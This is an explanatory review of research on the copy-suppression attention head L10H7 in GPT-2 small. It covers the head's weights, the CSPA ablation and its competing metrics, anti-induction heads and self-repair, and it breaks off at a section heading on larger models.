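GPT-2 small is overconfident on this measure. Most heads increase the overconfidence, but L10H7 reduces it, and 11.10 and 8.10 again stand out too. The authors mistakenly write that removing L10H7's direct effect would push the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should leave the model more overconfident, as their figure implies.

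This is better evidence for hedging than the IOI study could provide, and it fits the reduction in average loss, since confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. But the authors warn that the better calibration may be incidental. A head that formed only to stop bad repetitions would also reduce overconfidence, because bad repetitions are one kind of confident mistake.

### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues distinguish the reason a head forms during training from the main way it lowers the loss afterwards, since the two may differ. For example, L10H7 may have started suppressing related word forms only after it had formed for some other reason, in which case this behaviour would not explain the head's origin. The researchers studied GPT-2 small after training, so their observations mainly show what the head does now. They offer three theories of its origin, which they call speculative.

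The first theory, close to the 2022 hedging conjecture, is that negative heads form to reduce overconfidence. Raising a token's logit reduces the loss by less and less when the prediction is right, but keeps adding to the loss when it is wrong. If all other tokens are treated as one alternative and x is the favoured token's lead in logits, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−x)) when the token is right and ln(1 + exp(x)) when it is wrong. Increasing x from 4 to 5 lowers the loss by 0.011 in the first case and raises it by 0.989 in the second, so it lowers the expected loss only if the token is right more than 98.9% of the time.

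The entropy and calibration results fit this theory, though the authors accept that they fit the others too. They propose looking at the sequences where the head helps most, ideally in versions of the model saved just as the head was forming, to see whether the wrong token was already so probable that more confidence would bring almost no gain. The theory also doesn't explain why training would correct overconfidence through a head that looks for words already in the text, since a model can be overconfident about any token. The reason may be that copying causes much of the overconfidence, but then the first theory starts to merge with the second.

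The second theory is that the heads form to correct naive copying. Most English words have what the paper calls the "update property", meaning that one occurrence makes a later one more likely. Early heads could learn to copy on that basis without checking whether a repetition fits, and a later head could then learn to correct them. The paper's evidence is the proverb that becomes "All's fair in love and love" without L10H7. This is thin evidence about origins, because it shows what the trained head does and not why training produced it. The Beijing example fits the theory less well, since copying was a reasonable guess there and the model may only have been overconfident.

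If naive copying is the cause, it should be present by the time the suppressing heads develop, and the authors suggest checking this in models saved during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that in three Pythia models, copying a repeated name did harm before a suppressing head developed, but it does not explain why copying comes first.

The third theory is that negative heads might form to cancel a bias towards repeating the current token. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. If w(t) is the vector for token t, the initial residual stream at that token contains w(t), and its direct contribution to the logit of t is w(t) · w(t) = |w(t)|². This is a sum of squares, so it is always positive and tends to be large, which favours predicting t again unless cancelled.

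The strongest negative heads the authors found were in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained, all of which have tied embeddings. The preprint also reports weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which don't have tied embeddings, so tied embeddings may make the heads stronger but can't be necessary. The theory also concerns a token repeating itself immediately, while in the Adobe and Beijing examples the head attends to a word several positions back. The authors propose checking whether negative heads mostly attend to the current token early in training. If they do, the longer-range behaviour could have developed later.

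The function words do not help us choose between the three theories, because under each one we would expect a negative head to mostly ignore them. Their vectors are shorter than average, which makes |w(t)|² smaller and may make the model less confident in predicting them. They also lack the update property.

The authors remark that if the heads form to suppress naive copying, "copy-suppression heads" is a better name for them than "calibration heads". They use the first name throughout, and their observations justify it as a description of what L10H7 does in the trained model, whichever theory of its origin is right.

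## Testing the description by reading weights and by ablation

The OpenWebText counts came from predictions where L10H7 helps a lot, which are a small part of what the head does. McDougall and colleagues therefore also tested the copy suppression description by calculating from the head's weights how it would treat every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, and by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression to measure how much of its effect on the predictions remained.

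### What the head writes

If the head attends to a single token, such as "love", and the residual stream at that position contains only information about that token, the weights determine how the head changes every logit.

By layer 10, a position no longer holds just the token's original embedding, so the researchers needed a stand-in for the head's input. They used the "effective embedding", the output of the model's first MLP (MLP0) when it processes the token in isolation. To support this choice, they subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, which suggests that later layers identify tokens from MLP0's output and don't need the original embedding.

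The calculation is a product of three terms:

W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E).

From right to left, the expression starts with W_E, which contains every token's embedding. MLP0 turns these into effective embeddings, the head's W_OV turns each of those into what the head would write, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns that into changes in logits. The result is the OV circuit's table of 50,257 rows and columns. Each column corresponds to an attended token, and its diagonal entry is the change to that token's own logit.

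If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. The diagonal entry is one of the ten most negative for 84.70% of tokens and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. The second standard is much looser, since about 2,500 tokens meet it in each column. Ranking entries within a column avoids a problem with the normalisation step, because multiplying a column by a positive number does not change the order. However, the ranking ignores how negative an entry is, so a token can pass even if the head barely lowers its logit.

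Wang and colleagues ran nearly the same calculation in 2022, but only on names. The new result covers the whole vocabulary and did not require choosing any text.

The paper says that the head suppresses 84.70% of the tokens it attends to, but the calculation counts each token in the vocabulary once, however common or rare it is. The 78.24% figure from OpenWebText, for pairs with more than 10% attention, is closer to that claim because it counts tokens as often as the head attends to them. The two figures are similar, and the authors take this as evidence that the result from the weights applies to real prompts. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned online assessment of the paper, points out that both methods rely on the same linear decomposition of the logits, so they are only partly independent. The OpenWebText figure does add a check with realistic inputs, where a position also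 carries information about the words before it.

Other researchers have since made this kind of comparison more systematic. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses only weights to score heads in several larger models for many relations, including suppression. It then measures how well the scores correlate with the heads' outputs, with and without surrounding context.

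### Where the head attends

The test of the QK circuit also uses an idealised case. The authors built a query from the unembedding vector of a single token, as if the earlier layers predicted that token and nothing else. For the key they used the effective embedding of a single token, as if the head were looking at that word in the context. They calculated the attention score for every combination:

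W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E).

Each row of this table is a predicted token, and each column is a token the head could attend to. Copy suppression requires the head to attend to "love" when the model is predicting "love", so the largest entry in the row for "love" should be in the column for "love", on the diagonal. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens (about 48,100).

GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so the vector that stands for the prediction "love" is also the vector the model starts with at the word "love". A head could therefore produce a strong diagonal just by matching similar vectors, without responding to predictions. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit match vectors in this way.

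To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with effective embeddings on both sides, so that the query represented a position that contains the word "love" instead of one that predicts it. A head that matches identical words should do well on this version, but for L10H7 the diagonal entries ranked much lower in their rows. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, matched better when the query contained the word. For name mover heads, the diagonal entry had a median rank no better than 561 with any of the vectors the researchers tried. A strong match between a predicted token and the same token in the context is therefore unusual, and the second step of copy suppression requires it.

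The paper acknowledges that the idealised case does not fully represent how the head works on real text. A real query contains partial predictions of many tokens, along with everything else in the residual stream at that position. We can tell from the weights how the head would respond to a pure prediction of "love", but we need to intervene on real text to find out whether that response produces the attention we see there.

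### Deleting everything except copy suppression

Copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) was designed to test the description. Unlike an ordinary ablation, it removes only what the description leaves out, so it should do little damage if the description is good.

In the prompt "All's fair in love and", the destination is "and", where the model predicts the next word. The head's output there is a sum of terms called result vectors, one for each source token.

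The QK part of CSPA selects which of these vectors to keep. It applies the logit lens at "and", just before the head, and ranks the tokens in the context by how probable they are as the next word. CSPA keeps the vectors from the top 5% and replaces the rest with averages. In the example, the model is predicting "love", so the vector from "love" stays, while those from "fair", "in" and the other tokens lose their prompt-specific information.

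The OV part trims the vectors that remain. It projects the vector from "love" onto the unembedding vector of "love" and keeps the result only if it is negative. If r is the result vector from source token s, and û(s) is the unembedding vector of s scaled to length one, what survives is

r′ = min(0, r · û(s)) û(s).

The ablation removes everything else the head wrote after attending to "love", including any increase in the logit of "love" and any change to the logits of unrelated words. The logit of a related word such as "loved" still falls a little, because the unembedding vectors of the two words overlap.

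Next, the authors compared the model's predictions under CSPA with those of the intact model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and q(t) is the probability after an ablation, the divergence is

D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)).

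They averaged this over OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for a mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the logits, and defined

effect explained = 1 − D(CSPA) / D(mean ablation).

A score of 100% means that CSPA changes nothing, and 0% means that it does as much damage as removing the head.

To apply the formula to the invented example of "love", "war" and "peace", suppose the intact head adds −2 to the logit of "love", mean ablation leaves −0.3, and CSPA keeps −1.5.

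| Version of the head | Added to the logit of "love" | Probability of "love" | Divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −2 | 24.5% | 0 |
| CSPA | −1.5 | 34.8% | 0.025 |
| Mean ablation | −0.3 | 64.0% | 0.323 |

The effect explained is 1 − 0.025/0.323, or about 92%, even though CSPA lost 29% of the logits that mean ablation removes (0.5 of 1.7). The two percentages differ because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error in the logits, so halving the error reduces the divergence to about a quarter.

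On OpenWebText, L10H7 scored as follows.

| Ablation | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK part only | 95.2% |
| OV part only | 81.1% |
| Both parts (CSPA) | 76.9% |
| Both parts, on the 1% of completions where mean ablation changes the prediction most | 88.1% |

Most of the loss comes from the OV part. Restricting the head to tokens the model is already predicting loses less than five percentage points, but restricting what it writes to a push against the attended token loses almost nineteen. Semantic copy suppression probably accounts for some of this. When the head attends to "prisons" and mainly lowers "prison", the OV part keeps only the push against "prisons" and any of the push against "prison" that lies in the same direction.

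The 88.1% in the last row shows that CSPA preserves more of the head's effect where that effect is large. The overall score is a ratio of two averages, so completions where the head has a large effect dominate it. The description fits less well on the many completions where the head has little effect, but errors there make little difference to the prediction.

McDougall and colleagues claim on this basis that "at least 76.9%" of the head's role is copy suppression. "At least" is partly reasonable because CSPA deletes some effects that one would want to count, such as the suppression of related word forms. But the QK part can also keep too much. It keeps the top 5% of source tokens, or 50 in a context of 1,000, even if the model gives none of them a high probability. CSPA can therefore preserve the head's effect of lowering the logit of a word that the model hardly expected, even though the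 first step of copy suppression did not occur. This probably inflates the score only a little, because lowering the logit of an improbable token barely changes the prediction. Even so, the figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low, not the firm lower limit that "at least" suggests.

### Different measures, different percentages

The authors also calculated the effect explained using loss instead of KL divergence. KL divergence measures how much the head changes the model's predictions, for better or worse, while loss measures whether the changes help. The two methods they used for this calculation gave very different results.

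| What the authors averaged | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the intact model | 76.9% |
| Change in loss, with increases and decreases cancelling | 82% |
| Size of the change in loss, ignoring its direction | 45% |

To see how the two loss figures can differ so much, suppose there are only two completions. Mean ablation raises the loss by 0.5 on one and lowers it by 0.3 on the other. CSPA raises it by 0.2 on the first and lowers it by 0.2 on the second. The net change under CSPA is zero, so the first loss measure gives 100%. If we ignore direction, CSPA changes the loss by 0.4 in total and mean ablation by 0.8, which gives 50%. L10H7 harms almost as many completions as it helps, so much of its effect can cancel in this way.

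The 82% therefore supports the claim that copy suppression accounts for most of the head's average benefit. It doesn't show that CSPA reproduces the head's effect on individual predictions, and the 45% suggests that CSPA often fails to do so.

*Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head* attributes the low figure to effects that change the loss a lot but barely change the KL divergence. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.2% with the head and 0.1% without it. Removing the head then raises the loss by 0.69, a large change, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 because nearly all of the probability stays where it was. L10H7 affects some tokens in this way, and CSPA fails to preserve those effects because it keeps only the suppression of tokens that the model is strongly predicting. As this explanation predicts, completions with a large change in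 loss and almost no KL divergence were more common than completions with a large KL divergence and almost no change in loss. CSPA also did better on the 1% of completions with the most extreme changes in loss, where it recovered 73.3% of the absolute change.

Part of the gap may arise simply because the two measures scale differently with error. If KL divergence grows with the square of the error in the logits, a score of 76.9% corresponds to a root-mean-square error about 48% as large as that from removing the head. The absolute change in loss grows roughly in proportion to the error, so the same description could be expected to score only about 52% on that measure. This makes the 45% figure less surprising, but it also makes 76.9% less impressive than it sounds. As with the share of variance that a statistical model explains, a high percentage can go with sizeable errors in individual cases.

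*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers should specify an estimand, the quantity their method targets, because a word like "mechanism" can otherwise refer to different things in different papers. "The percentage of the head's behaviour that is copy suppression" becomes an estimand only when someone says how to measure behaviour. The copy suppression paper states its estimand in the main text and reports the other two figures in an appendix, but a reader who remembers only that the description explains 76.9% of the head will not know that another equally natural measure gives 45%.

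### The same ablation on other heads

If CSPA measures copy suppression, heads that do something else should get low scores. The authors ran CSPA on all 36 heads in layers 9 to 11, the last three layers of GPT-2 small. In one version they kept the whole projection onto the attended token's unembedding vector, positive or negative, which would favour both heads that copy and heads that suppress. In the other they kept only the negative part, as they had for L10H7.

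L10H7 scored higher than all the other heads, but many of them also recovered more than 50%. A score above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head does copy suppression, and L10H7's 76.9% shouldn't be compared with 0%. If a head with some other role can score 50%, L10H7 is only about halfway between that score and 100%. The published version of the paper mentions ongoing experiments with a stricter QK ablation, which was expected to give other heads lower scores, but it doesn't include the results.

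*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for auditing claims about minimal circuits, which includes causal interventions, comparison with null baselines and robustness on held-out data. The checklist was not available in 2023 and a single head is not a circuit, but these three items also apply to CSPA. The study includes an intervention and a comparison with other heads, though the comparison was less favourable than the authors might have hoped. It reports no score for CSPA on text held out during the ablation's design.

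### What the head responds to

CSPA does not show how the head finds the token it suppresses, because it keeps the intact model's attention weights and only discards the output from some source tokens. The 95.2% for the QK part therefore means that nearly all of the head's effect comes from tokens that rank high among the model's predictions. The head might still find those tokens through some other signal that tends to accompany a prediction.

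The weights suggested that the signal was the unembedding vector. To test this on real text, the researchers recalculated the attention score for each token in the context using only the part of the query-side residual stream that points along that token's unembedding vector. When scoring "love", for example, the head could use only how strongly the stream at "and" points towards "love". They did not change the OV circuit.

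This recovered only 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence. The comparable figure is the 95.2% that the QK part of CSPA preserved, since neither test restricts what the head writes. The researchers report that they had long believed the unembedding vector was the main input to the query, because all their earlier experiments were consistent with that.

In the worst failures, the restricted head often missed proper nouns and similar words. The intact head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the restricted head did. To fix this, the researchers included the unembedding vectors of all related tokens, such as plurals and capitalised forms, when scoring a token. They also fitted a scaling factor and a constant for each token in the vocabulary, so that the head could be more sensitive to some words than to others. With these changes, the score rose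 to 61%.

The repairs make the result harder to interpret. They add two fitted numbers per token, about 100,000 in all, which show which words the head is sensitive to but not why. The evaluation of the repaired version used held-out text, so the improvement should not come from overfitting. Even with the repairs, the unembedding vectors fell well short of reproducing the head's attention.

McDougall and colleagues write that the result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". They also examined the 57 completions out of 6,000 where the repaired version still differed most from the intact model. In 39 of them, the head had attended most to a capitalised word, and they infer that the remaining failures are mostly copy suppression that their method did not detect. This second conclusion is in tension with the first. It fits the capitalised words better, but it rests on a small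 number of cases, and a preference for names could also be a separate function.

Something else in the query must therefore matter. The researchers split the query-side input into a part along the attended token's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it, and found that removing either part often reduced the head's attention to the token. The perpendicular part tended to matter more on the same completions where the unembedding direction mattered more. There were few completions where only the perpendicular part mattered, though there should have been many if the head sometimes attended to tokens for an unrelated reason. The researchers are not sure what the perpendicular part represents.

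The IOI sentences give a slightly more detailed picture. The authors broke down the difference between L10H7's attention scores for the right name and the wrong one, which in their notation is

Δs = qᵀ W_QK (k_IO − k_S1),

where q is the query-side input at the last word, and k_IO and k_S1 are the key-side inputs at "Mary" and at the first "John". Because this is linear in q, each earlier component makes its own contribution. The largest came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, the heads that predict "Mary", which is what copy suppression would lead one to expect. But for both name movers, the part of their output perpendicular to the unembedding vector of "Mary" contributed slightly more than the part along it.

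The unembedding direction has an effect of its own. Adding increasing amounts of head 9.9's output along that direction to the negative heads' queries made those heads attend more and more to the right name. So a prediction of "Mary" draws the negative heads' attention to "Mary", but the name movers also write something else, not yet identified, that has the same effect.

The key side is also more complicated than was assumed in the weights test. On the completions where the head helped most, the researchers kept only the part of the key-side input for the two most attended tokens that lay along their effective embeddings. The head's attention to these tokens fell by a median of 0.09, which is large compared with its average of 0.21. The median fall was only 0.06 with a replacement input taken from just before layer 10, after blocking attention to everything except the current token and the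 start-of-text marker.

These results weaken the account of how L10H7 detects words the model is about to repeat, but not the observation that it attends to them. In the three-step description, the head detects the prediction of a copied token, but the evidence for what it detects is incomplete.

### Whether the percentage is circular

The researchers say they developed CSPA in repeated rounds. They wrote a version of the ablation, ran it on OpenWebText and used an interactive display to look for cases where it failed to capture behaviour by the head that clearly seemed to be copy suppression. They worked out why the ablation had missed each case, adjusted it and started again, stopping when it captured everything that "looked like copy suppression". This is how they discovered that the head suppresses related word forms.

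It also raises a doubt about the result. The researchers used their judgement of what copy suppression looks like to decide which failures called for a change to the ablation, then used the finished ablation to measure how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression. If they had widened the ablation every time the head did something unexpected, "copy suppression" would have come to mean "whatever L10H7 does", and a high percentage would have been guaranteed.

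Even if the team fitted the ablation to the particular texts it looked at, this is unlikely to matter much. CSPA has only a few adjustable choices, such as the 5% threshold, which leave little room for overfitting. The query repair, by comparison, has 100,000 fitted numbers. Still, a score on held-out text would have been easy to report and would have settled the question.

A more serious version concerns the meaning of the term. The narrowness of the final ablation helps here. For each source token, it preserves only a push in one direction out of 768, with one sign, and only if the token ranks high among the model's predictions. The head could have failed this test, and measured by the absolute change in loss, it largely did. The researchers' judgement shaped what CSPA keeps, but it could not determine how much of the head's effect would remain after everything else was removed.

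The weights provide the best evidence against the charge of circularity. The 84.70% and 95.72% figures do not depend on the ablation, the threshold or anyone's sense of what copy suppression looks like in a text. The diagonal entries could have been unremarkable, as they are in the QK circuits of most other heads, but two separate sets of weights each have the property that copy suppression requires. This makes it hard to believe that the team simply read the pattern into the examples. However, the weights support only the description of what kind of thing the head does, not the claim that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of what it does.

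Comparing L10H7 with other heads is a more direct check on the percentage. A procedure that counted anything as copy suppression would give every head a similar score, and L10H7 scored higher than the other 35. But the team had refined the ablation by studying L10H7, so one would expect that head to score well, and the scores above 50% for other heads show that the procedure is not very selective. A fairer test would compare CSPA with an ablation refined just as carefully around a different description of the same head.

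Researchers who had no part in the refinement found some support for the description. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) ablated both negative heads on factual prompts and found that they mainly suppress the country named in the prompt, not the answer. This agrees with the description on text the original team didn't choose, though the paper gives no percentage.

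Dahiya and Blondin handled a similar problem more cautiously in their study of Pythia models. In each model, they selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name, then measured how strongly that head attended to the repeated name. The average attention was high in the smallest model, at 0.934, but they write that such measurements characterise the selected heads and do not confirm the selection. The 76.9% can be read the same way. It measures how well L10H7 fits a description that the team developed by studying that head. The evidence that the description is of the right kind comes mainly from the weights.

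## Two earlier findings explained by the same behaviour

If L10H7 responds to predictions and not to a particular task, it should suppress a copied token wherever earlier layers predict one. McDougall and colleagues used this idea to explain two findings already published under other names. One was a group of heads that work against repeated patterns. The other was self-repair, in which later parts of a model partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier part.

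### Heads that oppose a repeated pattern

When "Barack" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Barack Obama", "Obama" is a likely next token. Induction heads are attention heads that make this kind of prediction. They rely on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position. At the second "Barack", the induction head uses that information to find the token that followed the first "Barack", attends to it and raises its logit. A single layer can't do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Obama" and the second "Barack" start with no information in common.

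Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, so that a head could not do well just by attending to plausible words. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads did well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. Olsson and colleagues called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among their unexplained curiosities.

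A negative copying score is weaker evidence of suppression than it sounds. To get the score, the researchers took a head's effect on each logit, subtracted the average effect and set negative values to zero. They then calculated a ratio r, which compares the remaining increase for the attended token with the increase for all tokens in the sample. The score is 4r − 1, which rescales r from a range of 0 to 0.5 to a range of −1 to 1. A head gets a score of −1 if it strongly lowers the attended token's logit, but also if its effect on that logit is average and it raises some others.

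McDougall and colleagues renamed these heads "anti-induction heads" and suspected that they were suppressing copies. In a post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing illustrate the pattern with "Barack Obama". Induction heads raise the logit of "Obama" before a late head runs. Because of that prediction, a copy suppression head attends to the first "Obama" and lowers the logit. Someone who tested the head only on repeated sequences would think it worked by finding the earlier "Barack", but it doesn't need to detect the repetition.

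To check this, the team scored heads from GPT, Pythia and SoLU models (SoLU models use a different activation function in their MLPs) on two tasks. The correct token was the repeated token in the random sequences and the indirect object in the IOI sentences. Each score was the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit, with the sign reversed, so a positive score means that the head lowers that logit. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores correlated strongly, though the paper gives no coefficient. The team found copy suppression heads in models as large as Pythia-6B.

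There are reasons to be careful with this correlation. It includes only heads with positive scores on both tasks, so it leaves out every head that opposes the right answer on one task and helps on the other. Both scores are also in logits, so a head that writes large vectors can score high twice even if it attends to the two tokens for unrelated reasons. The correlation also pools models of different sizes. The researchers report that larger models have weaker copy suppression heads, and if heads in small models tend to have larger effects of every kind, mixing small and large models will produce some correlation by itself.

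A second comparison also included Llama-2 models and replaced the IOI score with one measured on OpenWebText. The researchers chose positions where the model's top prediction, read with the logit lens, was a token already in the context. They measured how much each head lowered that token's logit by attending to it. No head suppressed tokens on one test and promoted them on the other, and head size could explain a correlation more easily than it could explain this. But some heads suppressed tokens only on OpenWebText, and others only on the repeated sequences.

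A head might suppress on only one of the tests for several reasons. A copy suppression head that responds mostly to names, for example, might do little on random tokens. A head that suppresses only on repeated sequences could be a true anti-induction head, which detects the repeated prefix directly. Removing the induction heads could distinguish a copy suppression head from an anti-induction head. The copy suppression head should then attend much less to "Obama", while the anti-induction head should behave as before.

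McDougall and colleagues conclude that anti-induction and the suppression of the right name in IOI are "consequences of the same core algorithm". This is reasonable for L10H7, because its weights show what it does with predicted tokens in general. For the other heads in the comparison, the scores show only that they push against the right answer, and the researchers acknowledge having no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the larger models.

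### Why removing a head can do less damage than expected

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads partly compensated. This compensation was puzzling because GPT-2 was never trained with heads removed, and it makes ablation a less reliable way to find out which parts matter.

Copy suppression predicts some of this compensation. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the negative heads subtract 1.2 in response. Removing the name movers takes away their 3, but it also leaves the negative heads without a strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress. Their −1.2 therefore disappears too, and the logit difference falls by only 1.8. In this example, the compensation comes entirely from reduced suppression of the right answer, and no other part of the model takes over the name movers' work.

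McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in IOI comes from each component. For a component c that runs after the name movers, let x(c) be its direct contribution to the logit difference in the intact model and y(c) its contribution once the name movers are gone. Its share of the self-repair is

share(c) = (y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i)),

where the sum runs over all the components after the name movers. In the invented example, the negative heads go from −1.2 to 0. If one backup head also goes from 0.2 to 1.0 and nothing else changes, the total is 2.0 and the negative heads' share is 60%. In GPT-2 small, the combined share of L10H7 and L11H10 was 39%.

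This number is a share of the net change, so any component that helps less after the ablation makes the total smaller and increases the other components' shares. It's not entirely clear which heads the researchers removed. According to the text, they ablated all three name movers, but the figure's caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the figure includes the third, L10H0, among the heads that respond.

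The researchers attribute almost all of the 39% to copy suppression because the negative heads' attention depends on the name movers. When they replaced what the name movers send to the negative heads with their output from sentences with three unrelated names, the gap between the attention on the right name and on the wrong one shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. This confirms that the name movers direct the negative heads towards "Mary". The negative heads may still be suppressing both names after the replacement, because a head that attends equally to both can lower their logits by similar amounts, which cancel in the logit difference.

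### Backup heads respond in the opposite way

Much of the remaining repair comes from backup heads, which contribute little until the name movers are ablated and then raise the correct name's logit. Backup heads and copy-suppression heads both increase the logit difference after the ablation, but through opposite changes in attention.

| Type of head | While the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Once the name movers are gone |
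|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Attends less, so it suppresses less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" | Raises its logit | Attends more, so it copies more |

McDougall and colleagues found support for this contrast in the weights. They combined each name mover's OV circuit with the QK circuit of each later head to see how the later head would treat a name that the name mover had copied. For each of the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, they ranked the name's match with itself against its matches with the other names. A median rank of 1 means the later head attends to copied names, and a median near 141 means it avoids them.

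If a later head were unaffected by what the name mover had copied, its median rank would be around 71. L10H7 and L11H10 had a median rank of 1 with both layer 9 name movers. Four of the backup heads from the 2022 circuit (L10H2, L10H6, L10H10 and L11H2) had medians between 114 and 141. Another backup head, L11H9, had a median of 39 with one name mover but 106 with the other.

The weights show which way each head responds, but not what triggers the response. The unembedding vector of "Mary" accounts for only part of the negative heads' response, as with L10H7 on ordinary text, and for very little of the backup heads' response. When the researchers removed the unembedding direction from the changes that reached the later heads' queries, most backup heads contributed about as much to the logit difference as before. Adding more of that direction did not reliably turn their attention away from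 "Mary" either. The backup heads must therefore respond to some other signal from the name movers, which the researchers have not identified.

Rushing later wrote that he had spent almost two weeks trying to demonstrate one hypothesis about self-repair with increasingly complex ablations. The results neither confirmed it nor entirely ruled it out.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

The 39% comes from one task in one model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text in several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on an unrelated text and measured

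self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

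One cause they identified does not involve any component responding to the loss. Before the unembedding, the normalisation step (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. A head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the stream longer, so removing it usually shrinks the factor to some smaller S′. In the simplest case, where nothing else comes after the head, the change in the logit is

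Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.2 to one token's 10-logit lead over another. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the number as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get it. Elsewhere in the paper they call it 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The share measure in the IOI study has no separate term for normalisation, so the 39% is a share of what heads and MLPs contribute.

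Some MLP neurons compensate much as the negative heads do. They normally cancel part of what an earlier head wrote, and they cancel less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure". In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that effect was largest. Different neurons do this on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They show that removing a promoter can also remove the suppression that follows it, even when the suppressing part isn't an attention head. These neurons aren't examples of copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues define it, because an MLP cannot attend back to an earlier token.

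Rushing and Nanda also doubt that backup heads are a separate kind of component. On general text, some of these heads move names even in the intact model. On the IOI task, they began doing so when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. This may be because several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also removes the signal that would activate the others. That fits a speculative view in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. However, induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair, which is evidence against applying this view everywhere.

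The two researchers first assumed models were repairing themselves on purpose. They now think much of the effect could be a by-product of ablation, which puts a network into states that no text would produce. Copy suppression fits this view because it explains some of the apparent repair without assuming that the suppressing heads are there to repair anything.

### How much the common explanation proves

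An explanation that covers several findings is usually more credible than one that covers a single finding, unless someone designed it to fit them all. These findings were not fully independent of the explanation, because Rushing's work on self-repair helped lead to it and the 2022 results on random tokens were already known. McDougall and colleagues added the 39% figure, the weights that link name movers to later heads, and the scores from other models.

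Copy suppression predicts that the head will work against repeated random tokens and that it will lower the model's prediction of "Mary" in a sentence about a shop. The older name "negative name mover" gives no reason to expect the first effect, and "anti-induction head" gives no reason to expect the second. Copy suppression also predicts the head's useful effect on text where repeating a word would be a mistake. This is good evidence that L10H7's behaviour isn't specific to one task, even though both tasks have a copied token as the right answer.

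Extending the explanation to other models is harder, since two heads can have the same effect for different reasons. McDougall and colleagues found such a case in one of the GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained. After they removed the earlier name movers, one head pushed less against the right name, as copy suppression predicts. On this self-repair measure alone, it would look like a copy suppression head. But in the intact model it attended equally to the right name and to the second mention of the wrong one, which neither copy suppression head in GPT-2 small does.

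Research on induction heads has run into a similar difficulty. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads, which they had defined by their behaviour on random sequences, might also carry out most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They had causal evidence for this in small models, but only correlational evidence, which they rated "medium", in large ones. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) cites a later finding that removing induction heads harms in-context learning less than removing function vector heads, which carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates. Induction heads still meet the 2022 definition, but they may account for less of in-context learning than the correlations had suggested.

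## Later studies and other models

Nearly all the detailed evidence for copy suppression comes from one head in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues also looked for the behaviour in larger models, but with fewer tests. Other teams have since come across the two copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small while studying what a model outputs when a statement in its context contradicts a fact it learned in training.

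### From GPT-2 Medium to Llama-2

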